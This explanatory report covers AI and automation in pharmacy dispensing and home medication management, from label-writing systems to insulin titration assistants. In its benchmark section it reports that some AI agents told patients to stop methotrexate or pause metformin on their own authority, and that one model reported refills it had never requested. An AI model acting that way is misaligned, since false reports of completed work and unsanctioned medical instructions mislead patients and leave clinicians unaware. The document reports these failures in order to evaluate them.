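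### From prescription to bottle

The woman's weekly methotrexate goes through seven steps in the pharmacy.

| Step | What happens | Automation in use | An error that can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | The prescription arrives electronically, on paper, or by fax or phone | Electronic prescribing | The doctor chose the wrong drug from a menu |
| Enter | A technician records the patient, drug and quantity | Software that fills in fields | The technician selects another patient with the same name |
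| Write the directions | The technician turns the doctor's shorthand into plain instructions | Suggested wording | "Once a day" instead of "once a week" |
| Check clinically | A pharmacist looks for wrong doses, interactions and allergies | Interaction alerts | Her record doesn't include the ibuprofen |
| Pick and pack | Staff or a robot count the tablets and label the bottle | Robots, cabinets and barcode scanners | Someone scans the right stock bottle but pours from another |
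| Verify the product | A pharmacist compares the tablets with the prescription | Image recognition | Two different tablets look alike |
| Counsel | A pharmacist explains how to take the medicine | Very little | She agrees, then takes it every day |

Counselling can also reveal earlier mistakes. If the pharmacist asks a patient which day of the week she takes her methotrexate, they will discover a label that wrongly says "daily" before she leaves.

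The clinical check takes the most judgement. Inspectors expect pharmacists in American hospitals to review nearly every order before anyone gives the drug, except when waiting could harm the patient, according to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*.

### Turning shorthand into a label

One doctor may write "t.i.d." and another "three times a day" for the same direction, as Amazon's Vin Gupta explains in Fierce Healthcare's *How Amazon Pharmacy is using AI to deliver medications faster*. The best-known study of the problem, which Gupta co-wrote, is *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It describes MEDIC, a system that suggests label directions to technicians at Amazon Pharmacy.

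MEDIC uses a language model in only one of its three stages. Suppose a doctor prescribes methotrexate 2.5 mg tablets with the directions "6 tabs PO qwk Mon for RA".

1. **Normalisation.** Hundreds of rules based on pharmacists' knowledge expand the abbreviations and correct typing errors. The text becomes "6 tablets by mouth every week on Monday for rheumatoid arthritis".
2. **Extraction.** A small language model labels the parts: the dose (6 tablets), the route (by mouth), the frequency (every week on Monday) and the reason. It has to copy what the doctor wrote, even if that is wrong.
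3. **Assembly.** The direction has no verb, so the software looks up "take" in a catalogue of medicines. It then puts the parts in a fixed order: "Take 6 tablets by mouth every week on Monday for rheumatoid arthritis."

The technician can accept or edit MEDIC's suggestion, and a pharmacist verifies the result. MEDIC offers no suggestion if the direction breaks any of five rules.

| MEDIC stops if | Example |
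|---|---|
| A part conflicts with the catalogue | "Apply" for a tablet |
| A part has more than one value | One tablet in the morning and two at bedtime |
| There is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs one | "6 tablets every week", with no verb in the catalogue |
| There is no frequency | "Take 6 tablets by mouth" |
| A tablet or capsule has no dose | "Take by mouth every week" |

These rules check whether a direction is complete and consistent, but not whether it is right for the patient. If the doctor had written "daily" by mistake and MEDIC's catalogue listed no frequency for methotrexate, MEDIC would copy the error and the pharmacist would have to catch it.

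MEDIC has a second function that can help when a doctor writes "weekly" and the technician types "daily". It extracts the parts of the doctor's and the technician's texts and flags any difference between them. It flagged 95.1% of past errors that pharmacists had sent back for correction, but it did not match that rate in live use.

### Comparing MEDIC with other language models

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two systems that wrote the whole direction. One was T5, an older language model that they trained on 1.5 million directions from Amazon Pharmacy. The other was a version of Anthropic's Claude from 2023 or earlier, given up to ten examples in its prompt. Reviewers counted how many of the suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions would have caused a near miss if a technician had used them.

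T5 produced 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC, and the best version of Claude produced 4.38 times as many. One of Claude's errors added a bedtime dose of insulin, which could have been fatal. The study gives only ratios because Amazon kept the error rates confidential, so it doesn't show how often MEDIC was wrong.

MEDIC did better than T5 overall only because it could skip prescriptions, and it made no suggestion for about a fifth of them. On the rest, T5 made 42% fewer errors than MEDIC. But T5 also wrote directions for the difficult prescriptions that MEDIC skipped, often badly, and its confidence scores were too high to show which directions a person should check.

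The result for Claude is now mainly of historical interest. Pais and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and Gemini Pro on a few invented directions in December 2023, and all the general models improved when the prompt included facts from the medicines catalogue. A current model with the same catalogue would probably do much better. The stopping rules would still be worth keeping, because they need little computing power and don't depend on the model detecting its own mistakes.

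### What happened when Amazon used it

When Amazon Pharmacy replaced an older suggestion system with MEDIC, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (confidence interval 26% to 40%). Technicians adopted more of the suggestions and made 44% fewer edits to those they adopted. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed.

Fewer near misses can mean that technicians made fewer errors or that pharmacists caught fewer. Suppose technicians originally made 100 errors and pharmacists caught 90.

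| | Errors made | Near misses | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| After, if the labels improved | 67 | 60 | 7 |
| After, if pharmacists checked less carefully | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Near misses could fall by a third because labels improved or because pharmacists caught fewer errors. Better labels are the more likely explanation, since pharmacists would have to become much worse at checking to cause a fall that large. But fluent suggestions could make them somewhat less careful (automation bias), and the study did not measure errors that reached patients. A pharmacy could find out which explanation is right by having a second pharmacist recheck a random sample of finished labels.

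The study also left out directions with several doses or times, such as one tablet in the morning and two at night. They make up less than 2% of the total but are more prone to error.

Amazon says that generative AI working with pharmacists has increased order processing speed by 90% and reduced human error. *Amazon Pharmacy Improved Prescription Processing Time by 90% with Gen AI*, a post from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, applies the same percentage to processing time. The two figures aren't equivalent, because a 90% increase in speed cuts processing time by only about 47%. The results of Pais and colleagues cover near misses and the use of suggestions, so they don't support either claim about speed.

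### A second reader for the clinical check

More recent research has tested language models on the clinical check. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, ran Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, on a server inside a Shanghai hospital. The software matched each drug's code to its official package insert and added the relevant text to the prompt. This reduced from 19.7% to 4.7% the share of prescriptions for which the model made a false statement.

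Two junior pharmacists then reviewed 213 past prescriptions, 62 of which senior pharmacists had judged inappropriate. Each reviewed one half alone and the other half with the model's flags, and they swapped halves after a two-week break.

| | Junior pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions found, out of 62 | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| Appropriate prescriptions wrongly flagged, out of 151 | 9 | 15 | 5 |
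| Average review time | 2.33 minutes | – | 1.12 minutes |

The pharmacists had fewer false alarms than the model, so they must have rejected some of its flags. But they also dismissed one correct warning. The review time excludes the model's processing, which the researchers ran in advance.

This is a strong result for a narrow task. In 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, the drug did not fit the recorded diagnosis, a mismatch that is easy to detect by comparing the diagnosis with the package insert. None of the prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction or a confirmed contraindication, so the study did not test whether the model would find one. The pharmacists had only one or two years' experience, and a senior colleague would probably have missed fewer than 28 errors without help.

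The study also can't show what happens when the model misses an inappropriate prescription, because the model flagged all 62 of them. Pharmacists who spend half as long on each prescription may look less closely at those without a flag. Researchers could test this by adding errors they know the model misses.

### Orders that look unusual

Other models flag orders that differ from past prescribing, as MedAware does. Hogue, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions*, tested one such model at a mother-and-child hospital in Montreal. They trained it on more than a million past medication lists to recognise which drugs usually appear together. For five months, 25 pharmacists rated new orders as typical or atypical before seeing the model's prediction.

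The model flagged only 26% of the single orders that pharmacists considered atypical, and 35% of its flags were right. It did better on whole medication lists, flagging 75% of those with at least one atypical order, and 49% of those flags were right. But a flag on a list doesn't identify the atypical order, and most of the pharmacists in the focus groups preferred the weaker predictions for single orders because they were more specific.

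The pharmacists agreed with 49% of the flagged lists before seeing the model's answers and 66% afterwards. The answers may have helped them notice things they had missed, or may simply have influenced them, as probably happened in the NHS study, so the ratings made beforehand are the better test.

Hogue and colleagues didn't think the model should work alone, because an unusual order can be correct and a common one can be wrong. The model used the name and form of each drug but not the dose or frequency, so it could not have distinguished weekly methotrexate from daily.

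*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a learned model with fixed rules and covers only anticoagulants. The system has 44 rules about patient factors such as weight and kidney function, and 1,129 about interactions. Any order that breaks a rule gets the highest risk score, and the model scores the rest. At three South Korean hospitals, pharmacists reviewed 1,880 orders and found 120 that needed an intervention, all of which the system had flagged.

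It also flagged 402 orders that needed no intervention. Pharmacists could therefore have found every known error by reading 28% of the orders, with between three and four false alarms for each real problem. That ratio is much better than for most of the alerts described earlier, and it is reasonable for drugs as dangerous as anticoagulants. But the tests covered only a few days at each hospital, which is too short to justify skipping the other 72%.

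Training these models is difficult because hospitals have few reliable records of past errors. Jeong and colleagues used 75,200 orders from 2020, of which routine review had marked 1.1% as errors. When pharmacists later examined every order at the same hospital for two days, they found errors in 2.6%. Some orders labeled correct in the training data were therefore probably unnoticed errors.

*Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies published up to April 2025. One study trained its model to predict cancelled orders, but only about 70% of those orders were real medication errors. Few of the studies tested a model at an outside hospital, and only one used a language model.

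### Robots and barcodes

Barcode scanning software compares the code on a product with the order and warns staff if they don't match. *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* found that dispensing errors fell from 0.0063% to 0.0035% after the introduction of a barcode system. Wrong-drug errors fell most in absolute terms, from 0.0030% to 0.0013%. This was another before-and-after study, but scanning directly prevents wrong-drug errors, so it probably caused much of the drop.

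The starting error rate was more than 200 times lower than the 1.5% for American community pharmacies. Different ways of counting errors probably explain most of this gap, and the 44% relative fall is more informative than either rate.

Barcodes still depend on staff using them properly. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* notes that people make mistakes with scanners and work around them, for example by scanning one box twice instead of scanning two boxes. Scanning also doesn't check whether the instructions are right. The child's mislabelled phenobarbital would have passed a barcode check because the product itself was correct.

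Dispensing robots store packs and pick them by barcode, while automated cabinets on hospital wards release individual drugs to nurses. These machines reduce picking mistakes but make loading mistakes more important. If staff put their own barcodes on the stock, a missing or wrong barcode may lead the robot to make an error with every affected pack. The pharmacy described in *Robotic Pharmacy Implementation and Outcomes in Saudi Arabia* avoided this by using the manufacturers' barcodes throughout, which also reduces the risk of dispensing expired stock.

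The main benefit of dispensing robots may be saved staff time. *Integrated electronic prescribing and robotic dispensing* (Beard and Smith, 2013) studied a 1,000-bed English hospital that connected two robots to its electronic prescribing system. Overall error rates did not rise, and the inpatient dispensary could move four staff to other work. Whether this makes patients safer depends on what work those staff are given.

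Queue, a robotics company, says its fully autonomous pharmacy can fill a prescription for any of 250 common drugs in under 60 seconds (PYMNTS, *First Fully Robotic Pharmacy Fills a Prescription in Under 60 Seconds*, 2026). This claim is about speed, and judging the pharmacy's safety would require error rates for both the filling and the clinical check before it.

### Checking pills from photographs

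Image recognition checks the tablets themselves, using their colour, shape, score line and imprint (the letters or numbers stamped on them). A barcode on the stock container can't confirm that the right tablets are in the bottle. *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model* reports an average precision of 98.5% across products. In earlier studies, pharmacists working without help were 95.7% to 99.7% accurate.

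In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 93% of the model's wrong predictions on the test images confused medicines of the same colour and shape. A tired pharmacist is likely to confuse the same pairs, so the model and the pharmacist are more likely to miss the same error than their separate accuracy figures suggest.

Lester and colleagues tested how AI advice affects pharmacists. Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with reference images, 100 times with the advice and 100 times without. Half saw only whether each feature matched, and the other half also saw a chart of the model's confidence. The researchers chose images on which the model was right only 79% of the time, instead of its usual 98.5%, so that every pharmacist would encounter enough errors.

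| Situation | Correct decisions without AI | With advice only | With advice and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Correct advice helped pharmacists find many more wrong pills. False alarms made their decisions clearly worse, leading them to reject bottles that were fine. Pharmacists who saw the confidence chart averaged 4.8 to 7.6 seconds per decision across the four situations, compared with 5.1 to 9.3 seconds for those who saw only the advice. Advice without the chart never saved time compared with working alone.

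Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's confidence protects pharmacists when the AI approves a wrong pill, but the evidence is very weak. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases and each group made 30 decisions in total, so the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is two decisions. Across all the trials, the group shown advice without confidence was slightly more accurate, at 94.2% against 93.1%.

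Wrong pills were also more common in the experiment than in a real pharmacy. About a quarter of the bottles contained one, so the pharmacists had good reason to stay alert. In normal work, they may check hundreds of correct bottles before finding a wrong one, and the AI will have been right nearly every time, so they may rely on it more than they did in the experiment.

Kim and colleagues studied the timing of AI advice with 50 pharmacists. The advice was either visible from the start or appeared only if the AI disagreed with the pharmacist's decision. Trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed by an average of about 16 points after the AI interrupted to disagree, compared with six when the advice was always visible. Mistakes by the AI changed trust about five times as much as correct advice did. The study's finding about which mistakes did the most damage is unreliable, because the number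 of observations doesn't match the design. A pharmacy that uses interruptions to catch errors should therefore keep false alarms rare, or staff may stop believing the correct ones. The study measured trust rather than accuracy, so it can't show which timing catches more errors.

### Calls, notes and insurers' approvals

In 2026, pharmacies also reported using AI for administrative work. One common use is prior authorisation, the approval American insurers require before they pay for certain drugs. David Mitchell of UC Davis Health says in an interview that AI has reduced denials and the time needed to submit requests, while staff expertise remains central (Steinzor and Mitchell, 2026, *AI Frees Specialty Pharmacy Staff for Patients*). Mark Makhinson of Mount Sinai in New York describes using AI for phone calls and clinical notes (Halpern, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Specialty Pharmacy Workflows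 in 2026*). Smaller pharmacies are also adopting these tools. *Real-world, effective uses of AI* (2026), from NCPA, the association of independent American pharmacies, features one in North Platte, Nebraska.

These accounts come from people who run or promote the services, not from controlled studies. They are good evidence that pharmacies find the tools useful, but not that the tools make few mistakes. Administrative errors can also affect treatment. A form with the wrong diagnosis can delay an anticoagulant by days, and an agent that mishears a dose on the phone can enter the wrong dose in the pharmacy's records.

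A drop in denials is also ambiguous. The AI may be finding evidence in the record that busy staff used to leave out, which helps patients get drugs they need. But it could also get a request approved by falsely stating that a patient had tried a cheaper drug. A pharmacy can tell the difference by comparing a sample of submitted forms, including approved ones, with the patients' records.

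## Managing medicines at home

Once the woman has collected her medicines from the pharmacy, she looks after them herself. A nurse on a hospital ward would notice and record an untaken tablet, but no professional watches her take her medicines at home, so an AI system has only the information that she, a relative or a device supplies. Mistakes can also go unnoticed for a long time. A missed apixaban tablet causes no symptoms unless a clot forms, and someone who takes a weekly dose of methotrexate every day may feel well for the first few days.

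An AI agent at home may remind patients to take a dose, answer their questions, or tell them to change the dose. A failed reminder usually means one missed tablet, but advice to take the wrong insulin dose can put a patient in hospital the same night.

### What goes wrong

Between 2000 and 2024, American poison centres recorded 115,071 medication errors that happened outside health facilities and led to a hospital admission, according to *Therapeutic Medication Errors in the Non-Healthcare Facility Setting Associated with Hospital Admission* (Nuguri, Kistamgari and colleagues, 2026). About 96% happened in a home, and 745 people died. People had taken or given the wrong medicine in 16.7% of cases, the same medicine twice in 13.9% and someone else's medicine in 11.2%.

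The admission rate nearly tripled over the period, from 7 to 21 per million people a year. An ageing population can't fully explain the rise, because the rate among people over 69 rose about as fast. The data depend on someone calling a poison centre, so part of the rise could come from more calls. Errors that lasted or recurred for more than eight hours were about twice as likely as shorter ones to have life-threatening or disabling effects (12.6% against 5.9%), which is a good reason to try to catch errors early.

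Missed doses hardly appear in poison centre figures because few people ring about a tablet they forgot, but researchers who visit homes find many. In *Medication safety in family caregiving of older adults*, Kiiski, Airaksinen and colleagues (2026) visited 21 Finnish families twice each and found errors in all of them, most often missed doses, wrong times and wrong amounts. Earlier studies they cite describe carers who struggled to tell similar-looking medicines apart or were confused by a different generic version. The woman could easily be confused in the same way by apixaban and Eliquis.

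Patients also often fail to follow medication changes made in hospital. *Failure to follow medication changes made at hospital discharge* compared what 2,655 Montreal patients collected from pharmacies with what the hospital had prescribed, and found that 44% had not followed at least one change. Patients who followed none of their changes had a 35% higher risk of dying, returning to hospital or visiting an emergency department within 30 days than those who followed all of them. The raw rates differed by only about 11%, so much of the 35% comes from statistical adjustment, and patients who follow none of their changes may differ in other ways. Still, harm from medicines is common after discharge. *Implementation of a medicine management plan (MMP) to reduce medication-related harm (MRH)* cites research in which 37% of people over 65 experienced such harm within eight weeks of leaving hospital.

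### Reminders and dispensers

Reminder systems differ mainly in how they establish that someone has taken a dose, and none of the common ones observes it directly.

| System | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app | She tapped "taken" | She tapped to silence the alarm |
| Smart dispenser | A compartment opened | She left the tablets on the table |
| Voice assistant | Her answer | She misremembered |
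| Connected insulin pen | The time and size of an injection | She also used an ordinary pen |

Wrongly recording a dose as missed can be more dangerous than wrongly recording it as taken. If a patient takes her apixaban at eight and forgets to tap the screen, a second reminder at nine may lead her to take it again. When the system can't tell whether she has taken a dose, it should ask her to check the medicine box or ring the pharmacy. For most high-alert medicines, the safe default is not to repeat a dose that may already have been taken.

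The records also affect any software that uses them later. *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem*, a 2026 review, notes that some connected pens support only mealtime insulin. The patient must then enter the long-acting dose by hand, and may forget to do so or enter the prescribed dose instead of the one she injected.

In a small trial reported in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023), 16 people with type 2 diabetes used a voice assistant that asked about their insulin every day. They took 83% of their doses, against 50% among 16 people receiving ordinary care. The comparison group had the same smart speaker, which reminded them daily to fill in an online log, so a daily prompt alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers calculated adherence from participants' logs, so someone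 who injected insulin but skipped the log may have looked less adherent than they were. The confidence interval for the difference was also wide, from 8 to 57 percentage points.

The assistant's users also had much better glucose readings. That is weak evidence that reminders improve health, because the assistant adjusted their doses as well and the trial can't separate the two effects.

Better adherence helps only if the medication list is correct. A dispenser filled from the woman's old practice record would give her the discontinued amlodipine every morning.

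### Answering questions and acting on them

Patients have long phoned a pharmacist or a doctor's surgery to ask whether they can take a cold remedy or skip a tablet. AI agents can now answer these questions and sometimes order refills. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested ten models in this role in *PatientAgentBench*. None of the models was Amazon's own.

Each model held 1,200 conversations with a simulated patient, played by another language model, and a quarter of the conversations were about medicines. The agent could see the patient's record but had to ask questions to learn the patient's underlying story. It had 15 tools, including ones to list medicines, request a refill and message the doctor. Two models graded every conversation from 1 to 5 on six aspects, using criteria clinicians helped write. A score of 3 was a pass.

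| Model | Clinical safety passes | Triage passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 32% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 56% | 32% |

Clinical safety covers drug interactions, dangerous advice and missed emergencies. Triage means asking enough questions to judge how urgent a problem is and what care it needs.

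Some agents gave instructions about medicines as if they were the patient's doctor. They told patients to pause metformin, a diabetes drug, or to stop methotrexate right away, without presenting this as general information or suggesting the patient confirm it with a clinician. Qwen3-Next-80B did this most. The advice may sometimes be right. The hospital, for example, paused the woman's methotrexate during her pneumonia. But a patient who stops because an agent told her to may have no date for restarting, and her doctor may not know she stopped.

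The same model often reported refills that it had never requested. At home, a false report can do more harm than an error message, because the patient stops trying to get the medicine and discovers the mistake only when the box is empty. The strongest models didn't report tasks they hadn't done. Software can prevent these false reports by showing "refill requested" only when the pharmacy system has confirmed the request.

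Even the best models had trouble with routine requests. They reliably recognised obvious emergencies, but when a patient with several medicines asked only for a refill, agents often processed it without asking how she was, so they would miss an unrecorded painkiller or a new symptom. The four strongest models all scored lower on purely administrative requests, such as changing a pharmacy, than on health concerns.

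The ranking at the top is somewhat suspect because the two graders, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also the two highest-scoring models. Vatanparvar and colleagues hid the models' names from the graders, but a model may still favour answers written in its own style. Clinicians who graded 75 of the conversations gave an average safety score almost a full point higher than the model graders did, so the model graders were strict overall. However, routine conversations that gave the agent little chance to show good or bad judgement scored 4 by default, which raised every model's pass rate. The gap between 99% and 56% is far too large for these problems to explain, but the difference between 99% and 98% is not meaningful.

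When the researchers built rules for clinical screening and safety into the agent without changing the underlying model, its pass rates rose considerably, to nearly 99% on all six aspects. They had used the benchmark's own results to write those rules, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere.

Testing with real patients is harder, and there is less evidence from it. Vatanparvar and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Draelos and colleagues, in which physicians found unsafe answers among consumer chatbots' responses to patients' questions. The review did not examine what patients then did with their tablets. A patient who misunderstands an agent's correct advice could still take a double dose.

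### A rule for adjusting insulin

Long-acting insulin is one of the few medicines whose dose patients routinely change themselves. People with type 2 diabetes usually inject it once a day, and the glucose reading before breakfast shows whether the dose is about right. According to *Type 2 Diabetes*, a review for American family physicians, stepwise dose adjustment, called titration, can happen as often as every two or three days, but appointments are usually months apart.

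*RSSDI clinical practice recommendations for the management of type 2 diabetes mellitus*, an Indian guideline, includes a common rule from American endocrinologists. Glucose is given in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL); 18 mg/dL equals 1 mmol/L.

| Fasting glucose | Change in daily dose |
|---|---|
| Above 180 | Add 4 units |
| 140 to 180 | Add 2 units |
| 110 to 139 | Add 1 unit |
| 70 to 109 | None |
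| Below 70 | Cut by 10% to 20% |
| Below 40 | Cut by 20% to 40% |

Suppose the woman uses this type of insulin. She left hospital on 14 units instead of her usual 20 and is now eating normally again. Her doctor tells her to average three mornings' readings before each dose increase, one of the methods in *Practical guidance on the initiation, titration, and switching of basal insulins*.

| Days | Readings | Average | Change | New dose |
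|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 196, 188, 192 | 192 | Add 4 | 18 units |
| 4 to 6 | 164, 151, 159 | 158 | Add 2 | 20 units |
| 7 to 9 | 128, 119, 122 | 123 | Add 1 | 21 units |
| 10 | 64 | – | Cut by 10% to 20% | 17 to 19 units |

The arithmetic is simple, and the risk comes from the inputs. If she had forgotten two injections in days 4 to 6, her average might have stayed at 192, and the rule would have added another 4 units to a dose she wasn't taking. Once she remembered every injection, the dose would be too high. The low reading on day 10 could also have come from a missed supper or an accidental double dose. *Intensifying Injectable Therapy in Type 2* (2024), a chart from the American Diabetes Association's standards, therefore advises looking for the cause first and cutting the dose if none is clear.

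An average can also conceal a low glucose reading. Readings of 62, 150 and 148 average 120, so a dose based on the average would increase by one unit, although the reading of 62 means the person needs less insulin. Software has to check every reading for a low before it calculates anything.

A clinician needs to set the glucose targets. The guideline allows higher targets for people who are older or more prone to low glucose. If her doctor had decided to stop increasing the dose once her glucose was below 140, she would have stayed on 20 units and might never have had the low reading.

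### From a smart speaker to a product

The assistant in the trial by Nayak and colleagues followed a rule of this kind. It ran on Amazon's Alexa between 2021 and 2022, before language models were in wide use, and used fixed rules for all its decisions. A clinician chose the starting dose, the target range and the instructions for each patient. Patients then checked in for about two minutes a day, reported their glucose and insulin, and heard their next dose. The assistant increased a dose only if the patient had given enough readings and taken enough of their insulin.

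Half the users reached their target within 15 days, while fewer than half of the ordinary-care group reached it during the eight-week trial. By the end, 13 of the 16 users had their glucose under control, compared with four of the 16 people in ordinary care. Average fasting glucose fell by 46 mg/dL among users and rose by 23 mg/dL in the ordinary-care group.

Ordinary care was a weak comparison, though. Patients receiving it had an average of 1.6 dose changes in eight weeks, against 7.3 for users of the assistant, and Nayak and colleagues attribute the benefit largely to frequent adjustment. Patients with a written rule and a nurse to phone might do just as well. In *Comparable efficacy with similarly low risk of hypoglycaemia*, an Italian trial, patients who adjusted their own insulin with a nurse's help did about as well as those whose doctors adjusted it. A fairer test would compare the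 assistant with nurse-supported self-adjustment.

Users had 11 episodes of mildly low glucose and the other group had 10. Nobody had a severe episode, but 16 users are too few to show that the system is safe. If it caused severe low glucose in one user in 20 over eight weeks, there would still be a 44% chance of no cases in a trial of this size.

The successor is UpDoc, a company founded three months after the trial ended, according to DHInsights. Its chief executive, Sharif Vakili, was one of the trial's researchers. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 UpDoc announced US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance of its insulin software, which the company describes as the first medical-device software with a language model that talks to patients.

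UpDoc separates conversation from dosing. The patient can report her readings by voice or text, but a separate component calculates the dose from settings that a clinician has entered, including a maximum. The same readings always produce the same dose. This design is sensible because a badly worded reply can't alter the formula. The conversational part could still record "fifteen units" as "fifty", so reading each number back to the patient matters as much as the formula.

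The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes usability tests with patients and clinicians but marks clinical studies as "Not applicable". The 2023 trial is therefore still the closest evidence on outcomes, although the assistant it tested did not use a language model.

Other research on AI and insulin dosing is mostly small and short. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) found seven randomised trials, none of which showed an increase in severe low glucose. In the strongest trial, a system in Chinese hospitals kept patients' glucose in range 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.6% for senior specialists. The trial lasted five days, and doctors reviewed the system's recommendations, accepting 98.9% of them. Patients at home would have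 neither this review nor the hospital's monitoring.

### When a sensor closes the loop

Automated insulin delivery adjusts doses without a conversation with the user. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm uses the readings to raise, lower or stop the flow from an insulin pump. Most systems are "hybrid", meaning the user still has to enter meals. Nobody approves the individual doses, but each automatic adjustment is small and the next reading shows its effect. A titration assistant, by contrast, makes a few larger changes based on numbers a person reports.

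The systems also limit what the algorithm may do. If glucose keeps rising despite extra insulin, Omnipod 5, a pump worn on the skin, can restrict automatic delivery and prompt the user to check for a fault. Without such a limit, a blocked tube or a bad sensor could cause the algorithm to keep increasing the dose.

Automated insulin delivery has a much longer safety record than conversational agents, and a good but uneven one. *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis*, by Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, followed 13,922 people aged two to 20 with type 1 diabetes. About half used an automated system, and the others used a pump and sensor without automatic control.

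| Per 100 patients a year | Automated | Not automated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe low glucose | 5.59 | 6.63 |
| Coma from low glucose | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Ketoacidosis | 1.74 | 0.96 |

For every 1,000 people treated for a year, the automated group had about three fewer comas and eight more cases of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body has too little insulin. The difference in severe low glucose could be due to chance. The groups were not randomised, but *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a meta-analysis of trials, also found more ketoacidosis in the automated groups, which had seven of the eight cases.

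The algorithm probably did not cause most of these cases. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, traced them to failed infusion sets, the tubing that carries insulin into the body, or to people not using the device as intended. Pumps deliver only fast-acting insulin, so a patient whose tube comes loose has no long-acting insulin as a backup. Users who trust the automation may also check less often and so would notice a problem later. Adults may do better. In *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control*, a study of people who started on Omnipod 5, emergency visits and admissions for high glucose or ketoacidosis fell from 15 in the year before to six in the year after.

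Recent recalls show how faults get past the safeguards. Some Omnipod 5 units had a small tear that let insulin leak inside the device, sometimes without setting off an alarm. The manufacturer had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April 2026, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*. Some FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors gave readings that were too low, which could lead people to skip insulin they needed. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* links these sensors to 860 serious injuries and seven deaths. A software defect in some Tandem pumps could trigger an unexpected extra dose, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*.

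A conversational agent that uses a faulty sensor's readings would inherit the same error, but it can also ask the patient how she feels. If her sensor shows 60 but she has no symptoms, or is thirsty and passing a lot of urine, the agent should have her confirm the reading with a finger-prick test before it recommends any change.

Despite these faults, doctors increasingly treat automated delivery as a standard option. ACP's *ADA's Standards of Care for 2026 released* (2025) reports that the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards no longer recommend that patients try other treatments or meet similar conditions before starting it.

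### Carers and care homes

The person using the system often isn't the patient. In *Enhancing safe medication use in home care*, 57.8% of informal carers reported at least one error in the past year. They averaged 13.5 errors each, but the number varied so much between carers that a minority must account for most of the errors. Carers averaged more errors with injections than with tablets.

Paid carers have a different problem, because several of them may visit the same person in a week. If the morning carer gives the insulin and forgets to record it, the next one may give it again, much like the double dose that Cooper and colleagues describe. A shared record that everyone updates at the bedside would help more than a chatbot. An agent could also ask the second carer to ring the first before giving a dose if the record doesn't show whether it has already been given.

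*Carers' Medication Administration Errors in the Domiciliary Setting*, a systematic review, found that carers make the same range of errors as professionals, and that researchers had tested very few ways to help them. The families Kiiski and colleagues visited had worked out their own methods, which included using pill dispensers, keeping a written list of doses, supervising doses and timing them to fit the household's routine. A new system should fit in with these methods. If a daughter fills a pill box every Sunday and an app separately tracks the original packets, the app's record can easily differ from what is in the box by Wednesday.

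In a care home, one member of staff may give medicines to dozens of residents in a single round. Scanning the resident's ID and the medicine pack can prevent mix-ups, but staff also have to judge whether a drowsy resident should have her next sedative, or whether they can crush a tablet that she can't swallow. Crushing a slow-release tablet can release the whole dose at once. An agent could flag this problem from the product's name and suggest that staff ask the pharmacist for a liquid. It should also clearly record who gave each dose, so that staff on later shifts can check.

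### Dementia, poor sight and language

Someone with dementia may confidently say they have taken their medicines when they haven't, so a system that relies on their answers depends on a failing memory. A locked dispenser and a carer's confirmation are safer. Kiiski and colleagues found that unsupervised doses and unlocked cupboards contributed to errors, and they recommend locked storage.

In PatientAgentBench, agents often did worse with simulated patients who said little, played down their symptoms or doubted the agent's competence than with those who were vague and forgetful. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, averaged 3.15 for triage with confused patients and 2.52 with sceptical ones. These results don't show that agents are safe for people with dementia, because a simulated patient who forgets details is a poor substitute for a real one who unknowingly invents them.

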